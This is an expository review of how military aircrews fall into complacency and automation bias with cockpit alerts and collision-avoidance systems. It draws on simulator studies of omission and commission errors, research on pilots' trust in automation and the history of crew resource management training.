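# Complacency, Trust and Teamwork in Military Aviation: Whether Crews Guard Against Automation Bias

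## Automated aids and crews in military aircraft

Complacency and automation bias are two ways people make mistakes with reliable automation. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means using the system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists have measured both in simulators since the 1990s, mostly with students and airline pilots. Military aircraft carry much of the same automation, and armed forces, like airlines, put a second person in many cockpits partly so that one can catch what the other misses. The experiments that compared crews with individuals found that a second person gave little or no protection against automation errors.

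In a hypothetical case, two pilots are climbing away from an airfield in a twin-engined transport when the alerting display shows a fire in the right engine. That engine's exhaust temperature, oil pressure, fuel flow and vibration all read normal, and nobody can see smoke. The pilots must decide whether to shut the engine down. They could lose the aircraft if they delay and the fire is real, but shutting down a healthy engine would needlessly remove half their thrust at low altitude.

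The alerting display is an automated aid, a system that monitors, advises or acts for a person who remains responsible for the result. The gauges supply the raw data, the direct information that the crew can compare with the aid's output in a cross-check. In this case the cross-check provides strong evidence against the alert. A crew that shuts the engine down anyway makes a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator study in which every pilot shut down a working engine on such an alert.

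In the opposite fault, the engine is burning and the gauges show it, but the alerting display stays blank. If the pilots do nothing because no alert has appeared, they make an omission error, which is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that defined omission and commission errors precisely. In a desktop flight task, 80 undergraduates watched gauges and a map while steering with a joystick, and half of them also had an automated monitoring aid. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the other instruments were always accurate. Students made an omission error if they did not respond at all to an event that the aid had failed to announce. A wrong button press did not count as an omission error, because it showed that the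 student had noticed something. Students made a commission error if they did what the aid directed when the gauges or the map contradicted it.

Errors are easy to count in that design because the correct source is fixed in advance. In a real cockpit, crews can't be sure which source is right, because gauges also fail and an alert and a gauge sometimes draw on the same sensor. A crew can also check properly, find the evidence ambiguous, and shut down a healthy engine because that seems safer. The shutdown is a harmful false alarm, but it isn't automation bias.

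A crew also cannot protect itself by doubting every alert, because cross-checking takes time and a crew with a real fire has little of it. On 28 September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 had an engine fire while climbing out of St. Louis. A cockpit light showed that a starter valve had stuck open, but according to Mosier and colleagues' account of the accident investigation, the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. When the fire alert sounded, they interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning. The investigators attributed the later hydraulic and electrical failures partly to the delay in critical steps such as cutting off fuel to the burning engine.

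### Automation that acts and automation that advises

A Ground Proximity Warning System uses sounds and displays to warn the pilot when the aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain, but the pilot has to pull up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detects an imminent impact, briefly takes control of the aircraft and flies the recovery manoeuvre itself. An autopilot also controls the aircraft, but it may do so for hours while a pilot supervises.

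When a crew has to check automation depends on whether it advises or acts. A wrong fire alert does no damage until somebody follows it, so the pilots have at least a chance to look at the gauges first. When an autopilot goes wrong, the aircraft is already responding to the error, and the supervising pilot has to notice the deviation and interrupt. Commission errors in the strict sense therefore come from following advice, while the typical failure with automation that acts is to intervene late or not at all. Auto GCAS is an extreme case because it takes over when there may be no time left for a person to check anything.

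Some automated advice leaves pilots little room for judgement. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System warns of nearby aircraft and displays an escape route. Mosier and colleagues point out that organisations or regulators may require pilots to put its commands, and those of the ground proximity system, above other sources of information. A pilot who obeys at once is then following the rules. Following an aid without cross-checking it is evidence of bias only if the pilot had the time, raw data and authority to do so.

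### Complacency, bias, trust and reliance

The definition of complacency depends mostly on the phrase "less often than the situation requires", and people disagree about what the situation requires. Some researchers hold that monitoring a system only as often as its reliability warrants shows good judgement. Mosier and colleagues find this idea reasonable on its face but object that, for extremely reliable aircraft automation, it would result in almost no monitoring. Their objection seems right, at least for engines and flight controls, because how often a pilot should look depends on how serious a missed failure would be as well as on how rarely one occurs. A count of a pilot's glances therefore can't establish complacency unless someone has first set a standard for how often the pilot should look.

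Mosier and colleagues use "automation bias" narrowly, for a flawed decision process in which a person takes the automated cue as a shortcut and stops looking for other information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief with case studies from cars, airliners and air defence, uses the term for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including reduced vigilance. The broad meaning is adequate for policy readers, but it counts complacency as bias, and the two may need different remedies. A pilot who never looked at the gauges has a monitoring problem, but one who saw normal readings and still shut the engine down has a problem weighing evidence, which looking more often may not fix.

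Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output. The two often occur together, but a pilot may doubt a collision alert and still obey it because the rules require it, or trust the autopilot completely and still fly by hand for practice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what respondents would do in the air.

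### Who is there to check

Military aircraft differ in who provides a second check, and some have no second person aboard to do it. The same fire alert shows how much these arrangements vary.

The pilot of a single-seat fighter such as the F-16 has no crewmate to consult. Another pilot in the formation can check the aircraft for smoke or flame but cannot read its gauges. The F-16 has only one engine, so a pilot who shuts it down because of a false alert has to glide or eject.

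In the two-seat AH-64 Apache attack helicopter, the crew members sit one behind the other, and in the F-15E fighter a weapon systems officer sits behind the pilot. For much of a mission, one of the two is busy with sensors and weapons, and is not cross-checking the engines while looking at a target. How much engine data each seat can call up depends on the aircraft. The seating also means that the two must say aloud much of what a side-by-side crew can communicate by glancing or pointing.

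Among military aircraft, transports such as the C-17 are the most similar to airliners. Two pilots sit side by side in front of largely the same instruments, and a loadmaster, who manages the cargo, may be able to see an engine through a window. Findings from airline crews therefore need the fewest extra assumptions when applied to transport crews, although crews dropping cargo at low level face pressures that airline crews do not.

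The crew of a large drone sits on the ground. The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, has a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who works its cameras. They cannot feel the aircraft vibrate or smell smoke. Everything they know about it reaches them through software and a data link, so a fault in either could corrupt both an alert and the readings used to check it. If the pilot and sensor operator then compared the alert with the readings, they would agree on the wrong conclusion.

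In the newest arrangement, the pilot of a crewed aircraft directs one or more wingmen, autonomous uncrewed aircraft that fly with it. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The wingman's software both flies the aircraft and advises the pilot on its condition. If a wingman transmits a fire warning about its own engine, the pilot is still flying another aircraft, may be alone in it, and may receive only a summary of the wingman's condition, without gauge readings to check it against.

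### Two meanings of teamwork

People who write about these arrangements use "teamwork" to mean two things. One is people checking one another, as when the second pilot reads the gauges before the first shuts the engine down. Giving two or more people the same monitoring task, so that one catches what another misses, is usually called human redundancy. The other meaning is a person working with a machine as a partner. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, adopts a definition of a human-autonomy team, more commonly called a human-machine team, as one or more people and one or more automated systems that depend on one another and must coordinate to complete a task. The machines they have in mind suggest courses of action, monitor the operator and warn of problems, much as a good colleague would.

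In a cockpit with two pilots and an alerting display, teamwork can mean the pilots checking each other or each pilot working with the display. The two kinds of teamwork require different experiments. Testing whether a second person catches automation errors requires comparing crews with individuals on the same faulty aid. Testing whether a machine makes a good partner requires varying the machine, for instance by having it explain its recommendations, and measuring how well the person and the machine do together. Good results in the second kind of study would not show that a second pilot catches automation errors. A machine could be an excellent partner to each of two pilots and still lead both into the same mistake, because both take their picture of the situation from it. Likewise, evidence that two pilots catch each other's slips would not show that a pilot and a machine will, since the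 machine may have no raw data that the pilot lacks, or no way to tell that the pilot is confused.

### Crew resource management

Crew resource management institutionalized aviation's confidence in people who check one another. It trains crews to use every available resource (information, equipment and people) to fly safely, and it grew out of a change in what caused accidents. According to Shively and colleagues, by the late 1960s and 1970s jet engines and better avionics had made mechanical failure much rarer, and crews caused most of the remaining accidents. Airline captains were used to a culture of strong, solitary decision-makers, and although cockpits now held several people, each still focused on an individual task. In two landmark accidents, the crew of Eastern 401 let a faulty landing gear indicator distract them until the aircraft crashed, and United 173 ran out of fuel.

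Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace the American programmes to a 1979 NASA workshop. Research presented there attributed the human error in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. That same year, investigators named two causal factors in a 1978 United crash: the captain had failed to accept input from junior crew members, and the flight engineer had not been assertive enough. United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981, modelled on a management course for corporations. Some pilots dismissed such courses as "charm school". Later versions dealt more with flight operations, and their name changed from "cockpit" to "crew" resource management.

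Current training includes a technique called "verbalize, verify, monitor". Before acting, a pilot states the intention aloud, a second crew member confirms that it fits what the crew is trying to do, and both then watch the result. With the fire alert, the first pilot would announce the shutdown of the right engine and wait. The procedure should stop a pilot who has a hand on the wrong lever. But it would expose a mistaken decision to shut down the engine only if the second pilot checked the gauges, which the procedure does not explicitly require. Comparing the plan with the alert would not reveal the error, because the two would match.

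Crew resource management training was originally meant to reduce error, and in 1999 Helmreich and colleagues worried that this purpose was being forgotten. When asked what crew resource management was, crews typically answered that it was "Training to make us work together better." Better teamwork is welcome, but it doesn't ensure that either pilot checks the display.

Military crews adopted the training early, though in their own way. Shively and colleagues date its introduction in military units to the 1990s, which seems too late. The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which ran its transport aircraft, co-sponsored a workshop on the subject with NASA in San Francisco in May 1986 (proceedings edited by Orlady and Foushee, 1987). In January 1989, Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) told a seminar of airline trainers that programmes had proliferated in both civil and military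 aviation.

Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm expected that accident rates would never support a strong conclusion about how much the training helped, because crashes are so rare and programmes vary so much. They instead studied pilots' attitudes and observers' records of crews on ordinary flights. The records showed that training with simulator practice and regular refreshers changed how crews behaved. However, these records came from airlines, and a change in behaviour does not show that crews made fewer omission or commission errors.

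## How complacency and automation bias lead to errors

Complacency and automation bias both lead pilots to stop checking the gauges, but they begin at different moments. Complacency develops while the system is working properly. A pilot busy with other tasks checks a reliable system less and less often, and is looking elsewhere when it fails. Automation bias begins with the aid's output. The pilot assumes that a fire alert correctly identifies the problem and stops looking for other evidence. The absence of an alert can have the same effect if the pilot takes it to mean that the engines are fine, so either process can cause omission errors.

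Most experiments on these mechanisms tested people working alone with the automation, so their results describe what an operator does without a crewmate's help.

### Attention moves away from a reliable system

A pilot can look closely at only one thing at a time, so each look at the engine gauges takes attention from something else. Suppose a pilot checks a monitoring system often at the start of a flight and finds nothing wrong, while the radio, navigation and flying keep needing a response. Having found no problems, the pilot begins to put off the checks, and eventually looks at the gauges so rarely that a failure can go unnoticed for some time.

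Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this process in two experiments with 40 non-pilots. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, participants tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised a system meant to detect malfunctions automatically. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

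The experimenters kept the automation's reliability constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched it between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied.

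The single-task result shows that the participants could read the display and recognize a failure. It also makes boredom an unlikely explanation, since watching one display for half an hour is duller than doing three tasks at once. Detection fell sharply only when the participants had to do the tracking and fuel tasks while monitoring. For pilots, this suggests that the risk is greatest when they have a lot of other work, such as when flying close formation on a tanker to refuel, and smaller in a quiet cruise.

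The effect of constant reliability is harder to interpret. People were much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, even though the constant condition included people whose automation was consistently poor. If people simply matched their checking to reliability, that group should have checked often. Perhaps the switches from good to bad performance reminded people in the variable condition to look. Reliability itself also seems to matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task manually.

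In both conditions of the 1993 experiments, the automation failed far more often than an aircraft's engine monitoring does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) brought the task closer to real flying, where an engine monitor may work for a pilot's whole career and then miss one fire, by having the automation fail only once in a session. Participants who also had tracking and fuel management to do were more likely to miss that failure than those who only had to monitor, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session. A single failure is a crude measure, because each participant either catches it or doesn't.

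After noticing a failure, a crew must still diagnose it and respond. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a paper on eye movements during supervision, describes how automation turns an active controller into a passive supervisor, who may then struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot who has been flying by hand has felt the aircraft's recent behaviour through the controls, whereas a pilot who looks up after ten minutes of automatic flight has to reconstruct it from the instruments. In an emergency, this reconstruction adds to the time already lost to late detection.

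*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it. This is plausible because people who practice with a system that nearly always works get more experience of checking it and finding nothing wrong.

### An aid's message ends the search for other evidence

Without an aid, a pilot would have to combine signs from several gauges to diagnose an engine fire. Engineers install alerts to replace this work with a single message. The error occurs when the pilot treats that message as a complete diagnosis. The other signs are still on the panel, but the pilot already has an explanation and a checklist to start.

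In a full-flight simulation, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave pilots an engine problem in which the automated monitoring and the traditional instruments pointed to different engines. Of the pilots who used an electronic checklist, 75% followed the wrong advice and shut down the engine it indicated, compared with 25% of those who used a paper checklist. The paper group's errors show that the situation was difficult even without the electronic aid, so the aid explains the difference between the groups but not every wrong shutdown.

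In Mosier's later simulator study, published in 1998, every pilot shut down a working engine after a false fire alert. The pilots flew for airlines, were used to glass cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and each flew without a crewmate. The automation also mishandled some events without any alert, and the pilots made omission errors in 55% of these cases.

Afterwards, 67% of the pilots recalled signs of fire that had not been there. They seem to have remembered what a real engine fire would have looked like, which made their decision appear better supported than it was. Because such a pilot could sincerely say that the gauges had confirmed the fire, accident investigators and squadron debriefers can't rely on a pilot's account to establish whether a cross-check took place. The false memories also leave it unclear when the mistake happened. A pilot may have skipped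 the gauges and falsely remembered the readings later, or may have glanced at them and seen what the alert had led them to expect.

The experimenters told some pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them check more. But careful pilots may also tend to describe themselves as accountable, or pilots who knew they had checked may have reported the feeling afterwards. Since the experimenters' instruction had no measurable effect, the finding is a weak basis for expecting pilots to cross-check better if they are told they are responsible.

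### Comparing people with and without an aid

When every pilot in a study has the same alerting system, researchers can't tell how many errors the pilots would have made without it. Skitka could measure this in her desktop experiment because students without an aid faced the same events as students with one. Each student responded to 100 events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong direction on another six.

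Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong directions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% of them followed it every time, even though the experimenters had warned that the aid could be wrong.

The aid still improved the total score. The average number of correct responses breaks down as follows, with the numbers for the faulty events calculated from the error rates.

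| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong direction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students gained about eleven correct responses when the aid worked and lost about six when it failed. This comparison is a little rough because students without an aid could not follow a wrong direction, and the totals add up only if Skitka gave them full credit on those six events. That scoring would make the aid look slightly worse than it was.

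The tradeoff is worthwhile if every event represents a routine radio call, since it gains five correct responses. But if one of the unannounced events represents an engine fire, a pilot would gladly miss several radio calls to catch it. Aircraft designers face the same tradeoff with a much better aid. The aid may reduce the total number of errors but concentrate the rest in the rare cases where it fails, which are the cases where a person was supposed to provide the protection.

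In Skitka's NASA report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. That is an accuracy of 59%, the figure in the published version. The report's discussion section gives 65% instead, probably through a mix-up with the rate of commission errors, which was 65% (3.92 of six).

The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students guessed that it announced about 81%, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors. They seem to have known in general that it could fail, but not to have acted on that knowledge from moment to moment. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered after the flights, however, so they may just have been describing how they had worked.

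### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The commission errors in these experiments have two possible explanations. The person may never look at the gauges, which Skitka calls a short-circuited analysis, or may look at them but give them too little weight because they conflict with the computer's output.

Skitka tried to separate the explanations with written scenarios that gave readers the information from both sources. In one, adapted from the engine problem in the 1992 simulation, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of each source ranged from 50% to 90% and an airport was either near or far.

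On average, students showed almost no preference between the gauges and the computer, scoring 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). If they had discounted the gauges, the average would have leaned towards the computer. Students mostly chose the source with the higher stated reliability, and divided about evenly when the two were equal. Some students did lean one way, however, and the most common scores were about a third of the way towards either end of the scale.

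Skitka concluded that commission errors arise because people fail to look. The inference is reasonable but indirect. In her scenarios, the students had no other tasks, no time limit, and an exact reliability figure for each source, which no cockpit provides. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge when someone lays out the evidence for them. A pilot hearing a fire bell might still see normal oil pressure and explain it away. The scenarios also don't show where the students in the desktop flights were looking, because nobody in the scenarios had to search for anything.

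Two further scenarios tested whether people simply prefer acting to doing nothing. In the desktop flights, the aid's wrong directions always called for an action, while the gauges usually indicated that the student should do nothing or do something different. A student who generally preferred to act would therefore have looked biased towards the computer.

In the car scenario, 69 students chose between stopping because of a possible engine fault and driving home. For half of them, the computer reported the fault and the gauges were normal, and for the other half it was the other way round. Students leaned towards whichever source recommended stopping in eight of the nine combinations of stated reliability. The exception was an unreliable computer with reliable gauges, where it made no difference which source recommended stopping. Students leaned towards stopping when the neighbourhood was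 safe, but not when it was dangerous.

In the nuclear scenario, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a reactor. They again leaned towards acting, most strongly when failing to act could release radioactivity. In both scenarios the students had no overall preference for the computer.

An engine fire alert shares the features that produced this preference for action in the reactor scenario, since it calls for a shutdown and ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. Some of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine may have been guarding against the worse outcome, and might have done the same if a gauge had given the warning and the computer had shown nothing. The 1998 study cannot distinguish this caution from deference to the computer.

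Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency and automation bias through attention. In their model, how much attention a person gives the raw data depends on the system's properties (such as its reliability and consistency), the person's own tendencies and competing tasks. When the person pays little attention and the automation is right, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that checking was unnecessary. The habit of not checking grows with every uneventful flight. Noticing a failure can interrupt the habit, but good automation fails too rarely for this to happen often.

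Parasuraman and Manzey therefore argue that automation bias depends partly on the same processes of attention as complacency, and is not only a faulty way of weighing evidence. Their account also allows for a case between Skitka's two explanations, in which a person looks at the gauge but the reading does not register. A pilot who did this would appear to have checked the gauge, and might remember doing so, but would have learned nothing from it. The false memories in the 1998 study fit this possibility, but they would fit equally well if the pilots had never looked.

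The model is useful for organising the findings but less useful for predicting a particular case, because it includes so many interacting influences that almost any pattern of errors could fit it afterwards. The 1993 single-task result is a better test of the attention account, which predicts that detection will recover when the competing tasks are removed, as happened in that experiment.

### Disputes over the concept of complacency

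Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures without establishing how often a person should have checked the instruments. Even someone who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will miss some signals, because a signal can come and go while they are rightly looking elsewhere. In Moray's view, only someone who checks less often than the optimal rate is complacent, and few studies had worked out that rate.

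The gauges in Skitka's experiment show how this could happen. A reading that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, so a student who checked that gauge every 20 seconds would miss about half of the unannounced readings. Checking that rarely would be negligent if the student had only the gauge to watch, but it might be sensible for someone who also had to steer continuously and follow a map, with an aid that announced nearly everything.

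One reply is that researchers don't need to know the ideal rate of checking if they have a suitable comparison group. Skitka's students without the aid responded to almost all of the six critical events while doing the same steering task, so it was possible to look often enough. The students with the aid looked too seldom to match them, yet steered no more accurately and reported just as much effort. In the 1993 experiments, participants whose automation varied caught 82% of its failures while doing the same three tasks as the other group, so a busy person could catch more than that group's 33%.

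These experiments only partly answer Moray's objection. They show that participants could have caught more failures, and that they caught fewer when the automation was steady or helpful. But they don't show that participants should have looked more, since a student who misses an event in a desktop task faces no consequences.

Sidney Dekker and colleagues, who study human error and safety, called complacency a folk model, an everyday label that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. If an investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator hasn't explained why the pilot missed it. They also objected that the label is hard to prove wrong and that people stretch it to cover very different events.

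The criticism is fair to many accident reports but less fair to the experiments, where complacency has come to mean something more specific than a pilot's attitude. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises the usual definition, which requires both infrequent checking and worse performance as a result. A pilot who looked often and still missed the failure would not meet it, nor would one who looked rarely but caught the failure. Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention also gives researchers something to measure besides the error, because an eye tracker can record how often someone looks at a gauge.

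The definition is still broad. The same paper includes some errors of commission among the possible results of complacency, so the concept again overlaps with automation bias, which narrower definitions were meant to prevent. Dekker's complaint about stretching the term is therefore partly justified, even for careful researchers. But the experimental effects don't depend on the label. People with other tasks miss failures of steady automation that they catch when they have nothing else to do.

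## Trust in automation and what pilots do with it

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley write in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025) that the trusted agent was traditionally another person, but that decades of research have found the definition also applies to machines. A pilot who trusts an engine fire alert expects it to report real fires and otherwise stay silent. The pilot can't be certain it will, and could lose the aircraft if it fails.

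Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define trust slightly differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability in relation to something else. Willingness is closer to behaviour than an attitude is, but is still distinct from it.

### Two pilots and one fire alert

Suppose a pilot distrusts the right engine's fire alert because it gave two false warnings last month. It sounds again while the pilot is flying by hand through a storm, close to the ground, with no time to check the gauges. The pilot shuts the engine down. The pilot relied completely on an alert they barely trusted, but an observer who saw only the shutdown would probably think they trusted it. It would also be unfair to call the pilot complacent if keeping the aircraft away from the ground had to come first.

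Another pilot has flown for ten years with an alerting system that has never been wrong, and trusts it but still checks its warnings carefully. When it signals a fire, the pilot reads the exhaust temperature and oil pressure before cutting off the fuel, because shutting down a healthy engine would be a serious mistake.

Neither example shows whether the pilot's trust is calibrated, meaning it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The doubtful pilot's trust is too low if a mechanic has since replaced the faulty sensor. The trusting pilot's trust may be too high if the system has never had to detect a fire. A pilot can have calibrated trust and still be complacent, knowing exactly how reliable an alert is but never looking at the gauges.

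The words "in the situation at hand" matter because a system can deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. On 4 November 2010, an engine failed on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's other systems. According to Mosier and colleagues, the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts on the electronic monitoring display, which often directed them to repeat actions even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots eventually stopped following its instructions and worked out what was still functioning. They still had reason to believe much of what the display reported about faults, but its logic couldn't take the whole situation into account when prescribing actions.

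Researchers don't always distinguish complacency from excessive trust or misuse. Ranes and colleagues describe placing too much trust in a system as "also called complacency", and Lyons and colleagues equate complacency with misuse. Defining complacency as excessive trust implies that lowering trust must cure it, but that claim needs evidence.

### Measuring trust in seventeen Army aviators

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, with bodily signals such as heart rate, or by watching what people do. Questionnaires record only what people are able and willing to report. Ranes and colleagues regard bodily signals as closer to a measure of stress than of trust. Behaviour is easy to record during a flight, but a researcher who treats use of the automation as a measure of trust can no longer test whether trust leads to use.

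Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory avoided this problem by collecting questionnaire and behavioural data separately. They tested 17 active-duty Army aviators, 16 of them men, who averaged 39 years of age and about 2,190 flight hours. Each aviator worked alone at a computer simulation, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time.

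The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each. The automation was roughly 70% reliable in two of them and 90% reliable in the other two. An aviator could turn it on for any task at any time, which the researchers called delegation. If performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt offered automation, and accepting the offer counted as compliance. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on.

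Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust technology. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist on how far they trusted or distrusted the automation they had just used. Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust gave higher ratings on the checklist, though this relationship was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance.

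The task was a much better predictor of delegation. With 17 aviators and four trials each, there were 68 opportunities to delegate each task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of them and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring, the task most like watching engine gauges, in 24.

Higher workload predicted compliance with prompts. Aviators' average workload rating was 20.78 on tasks where they followed a prompt and 15.85 on tasks where they didn't. This fits the example of the pilot in the storm, who acts on an alert because he or she has no capacity left to do anything else. But the prompts appeared only when an aviator was already doing badly, so following one may have been good judgement.

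For each additional 10% of the time that the automation was on, the task score was 1.06 points higher on average. The aviators chose when to use it, so this is only an association, although automation that did part of the work probably had some effect on the score. Greater reliance was not associated with lower workload ratings (p = 0.957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which would have taken effort. Or they may have turned it on when they were busiest, so that the heavier load hid any relief. The researchers recorded eye movements, which might help to decide between these explanations, but did not analyse them in this report.

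Aviators also left the automation on for longer when they turned it on themselves than when they accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues attribute this to a sense of control. A simpler explanation is that an aviator can delegate a task in the first second of a trial, whereas a prompt arrives only after performance has dropped, when less of the trial remains.

The difference between 70% and 90% reliability had no detectable effect on the aviators' use of the automation. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. The aviators may also not have noticed the difference, since the researchers varied reliability by adjusting the automation's speed and accuracy, and each trial lasted only five minutes. The published analysis doesn't compare trust ratings between the two levels, so it doesn't show whether the aviators' trust matched the automation's reliability.

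With only 17 aviators, the evidence about differences between tasks is stronger than the evidence about whether trust is linked to use. Each aviator contributed 16 combinations of task and trial, so the differences between tasks rest on many comparisons within the same person. A link between trust and use depends largely on differences between people. In this sample, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. The result counts against using a questionnaire to predict what an individual aviator will do, but it doesn't establish that trust has no influence on reliance.

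The aviators also had nothing to lose in the simulation, whereas Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability. The trials were too short for much complacency to develop. In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, it appeared after about 20 minutes. Leaving automation on isn't the same as complacency, because an aviator can leave it on and check it constantly. The aviators worked alone, so the results don't show whether a crewmate would have changed how they used or checked the automation.

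### Fighter pilots and the system that takes the controls

The stakes are much higher with Auto GCAS, which takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it or turn it off.

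Developers had been working on the system since at least 1983, and it "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Pilots didn't want to give up control of the aircraft and feared nuisance alerts, according to a profile of NASA's Mark Skoog by Service to America Medals, an awards programme. The fear of nuisance alerts is understandable, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and a system that pulled up too early could ruin an attack.

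The engineers therefore had to find out how late a recovery could begin. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. Auto GCAS has to act within that interval. Its designers ranked avoiding a collision third among their principles, behind doing no harm and not impeding the mission.

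Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had shaped their trust in the system. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably and because its recovery resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrows on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a crash approaches, let them anticipate when the system would act. The test record gave them good reason for confidence. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

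Test pilots are unusual because they repeatedly see a system work in conditions that squadron pilots hope never to meet. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* and found that trust was related to characteristics of the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Such a survey can identify factors associated with trust, but not what changed it. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study designed to follow trust over time.

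One account, in the awards profile, is that pilots changed their minds because the system saved a life within weeks of its installation. This is weak evidence because it is a recollection in a tribute, but it is plausible, since a colleague's survival demonstrates the benefit in a way that test statistics may not.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots*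 (2022), citing the Air Force Safety Center, gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

Lockheed Martin considers only one of the F-22 cases a definite save. In June 2020, a pilot flying in cloud over Alaska became disoriented, rolled almost upside down and began accelerating towards the ground before the system recovered the aircraft. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft before the system took control. The Safety Center counts that as a save too.

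The Alaska case also shows why trust in Auto GCAS works differently from trust in a fire alert. A disoriented pilot doesn't know that anything is wrong, so he or she can't decide at that moment to rely on the system. Trust is likely to matter earlier, when the pilot chooses whether to leave the system on.

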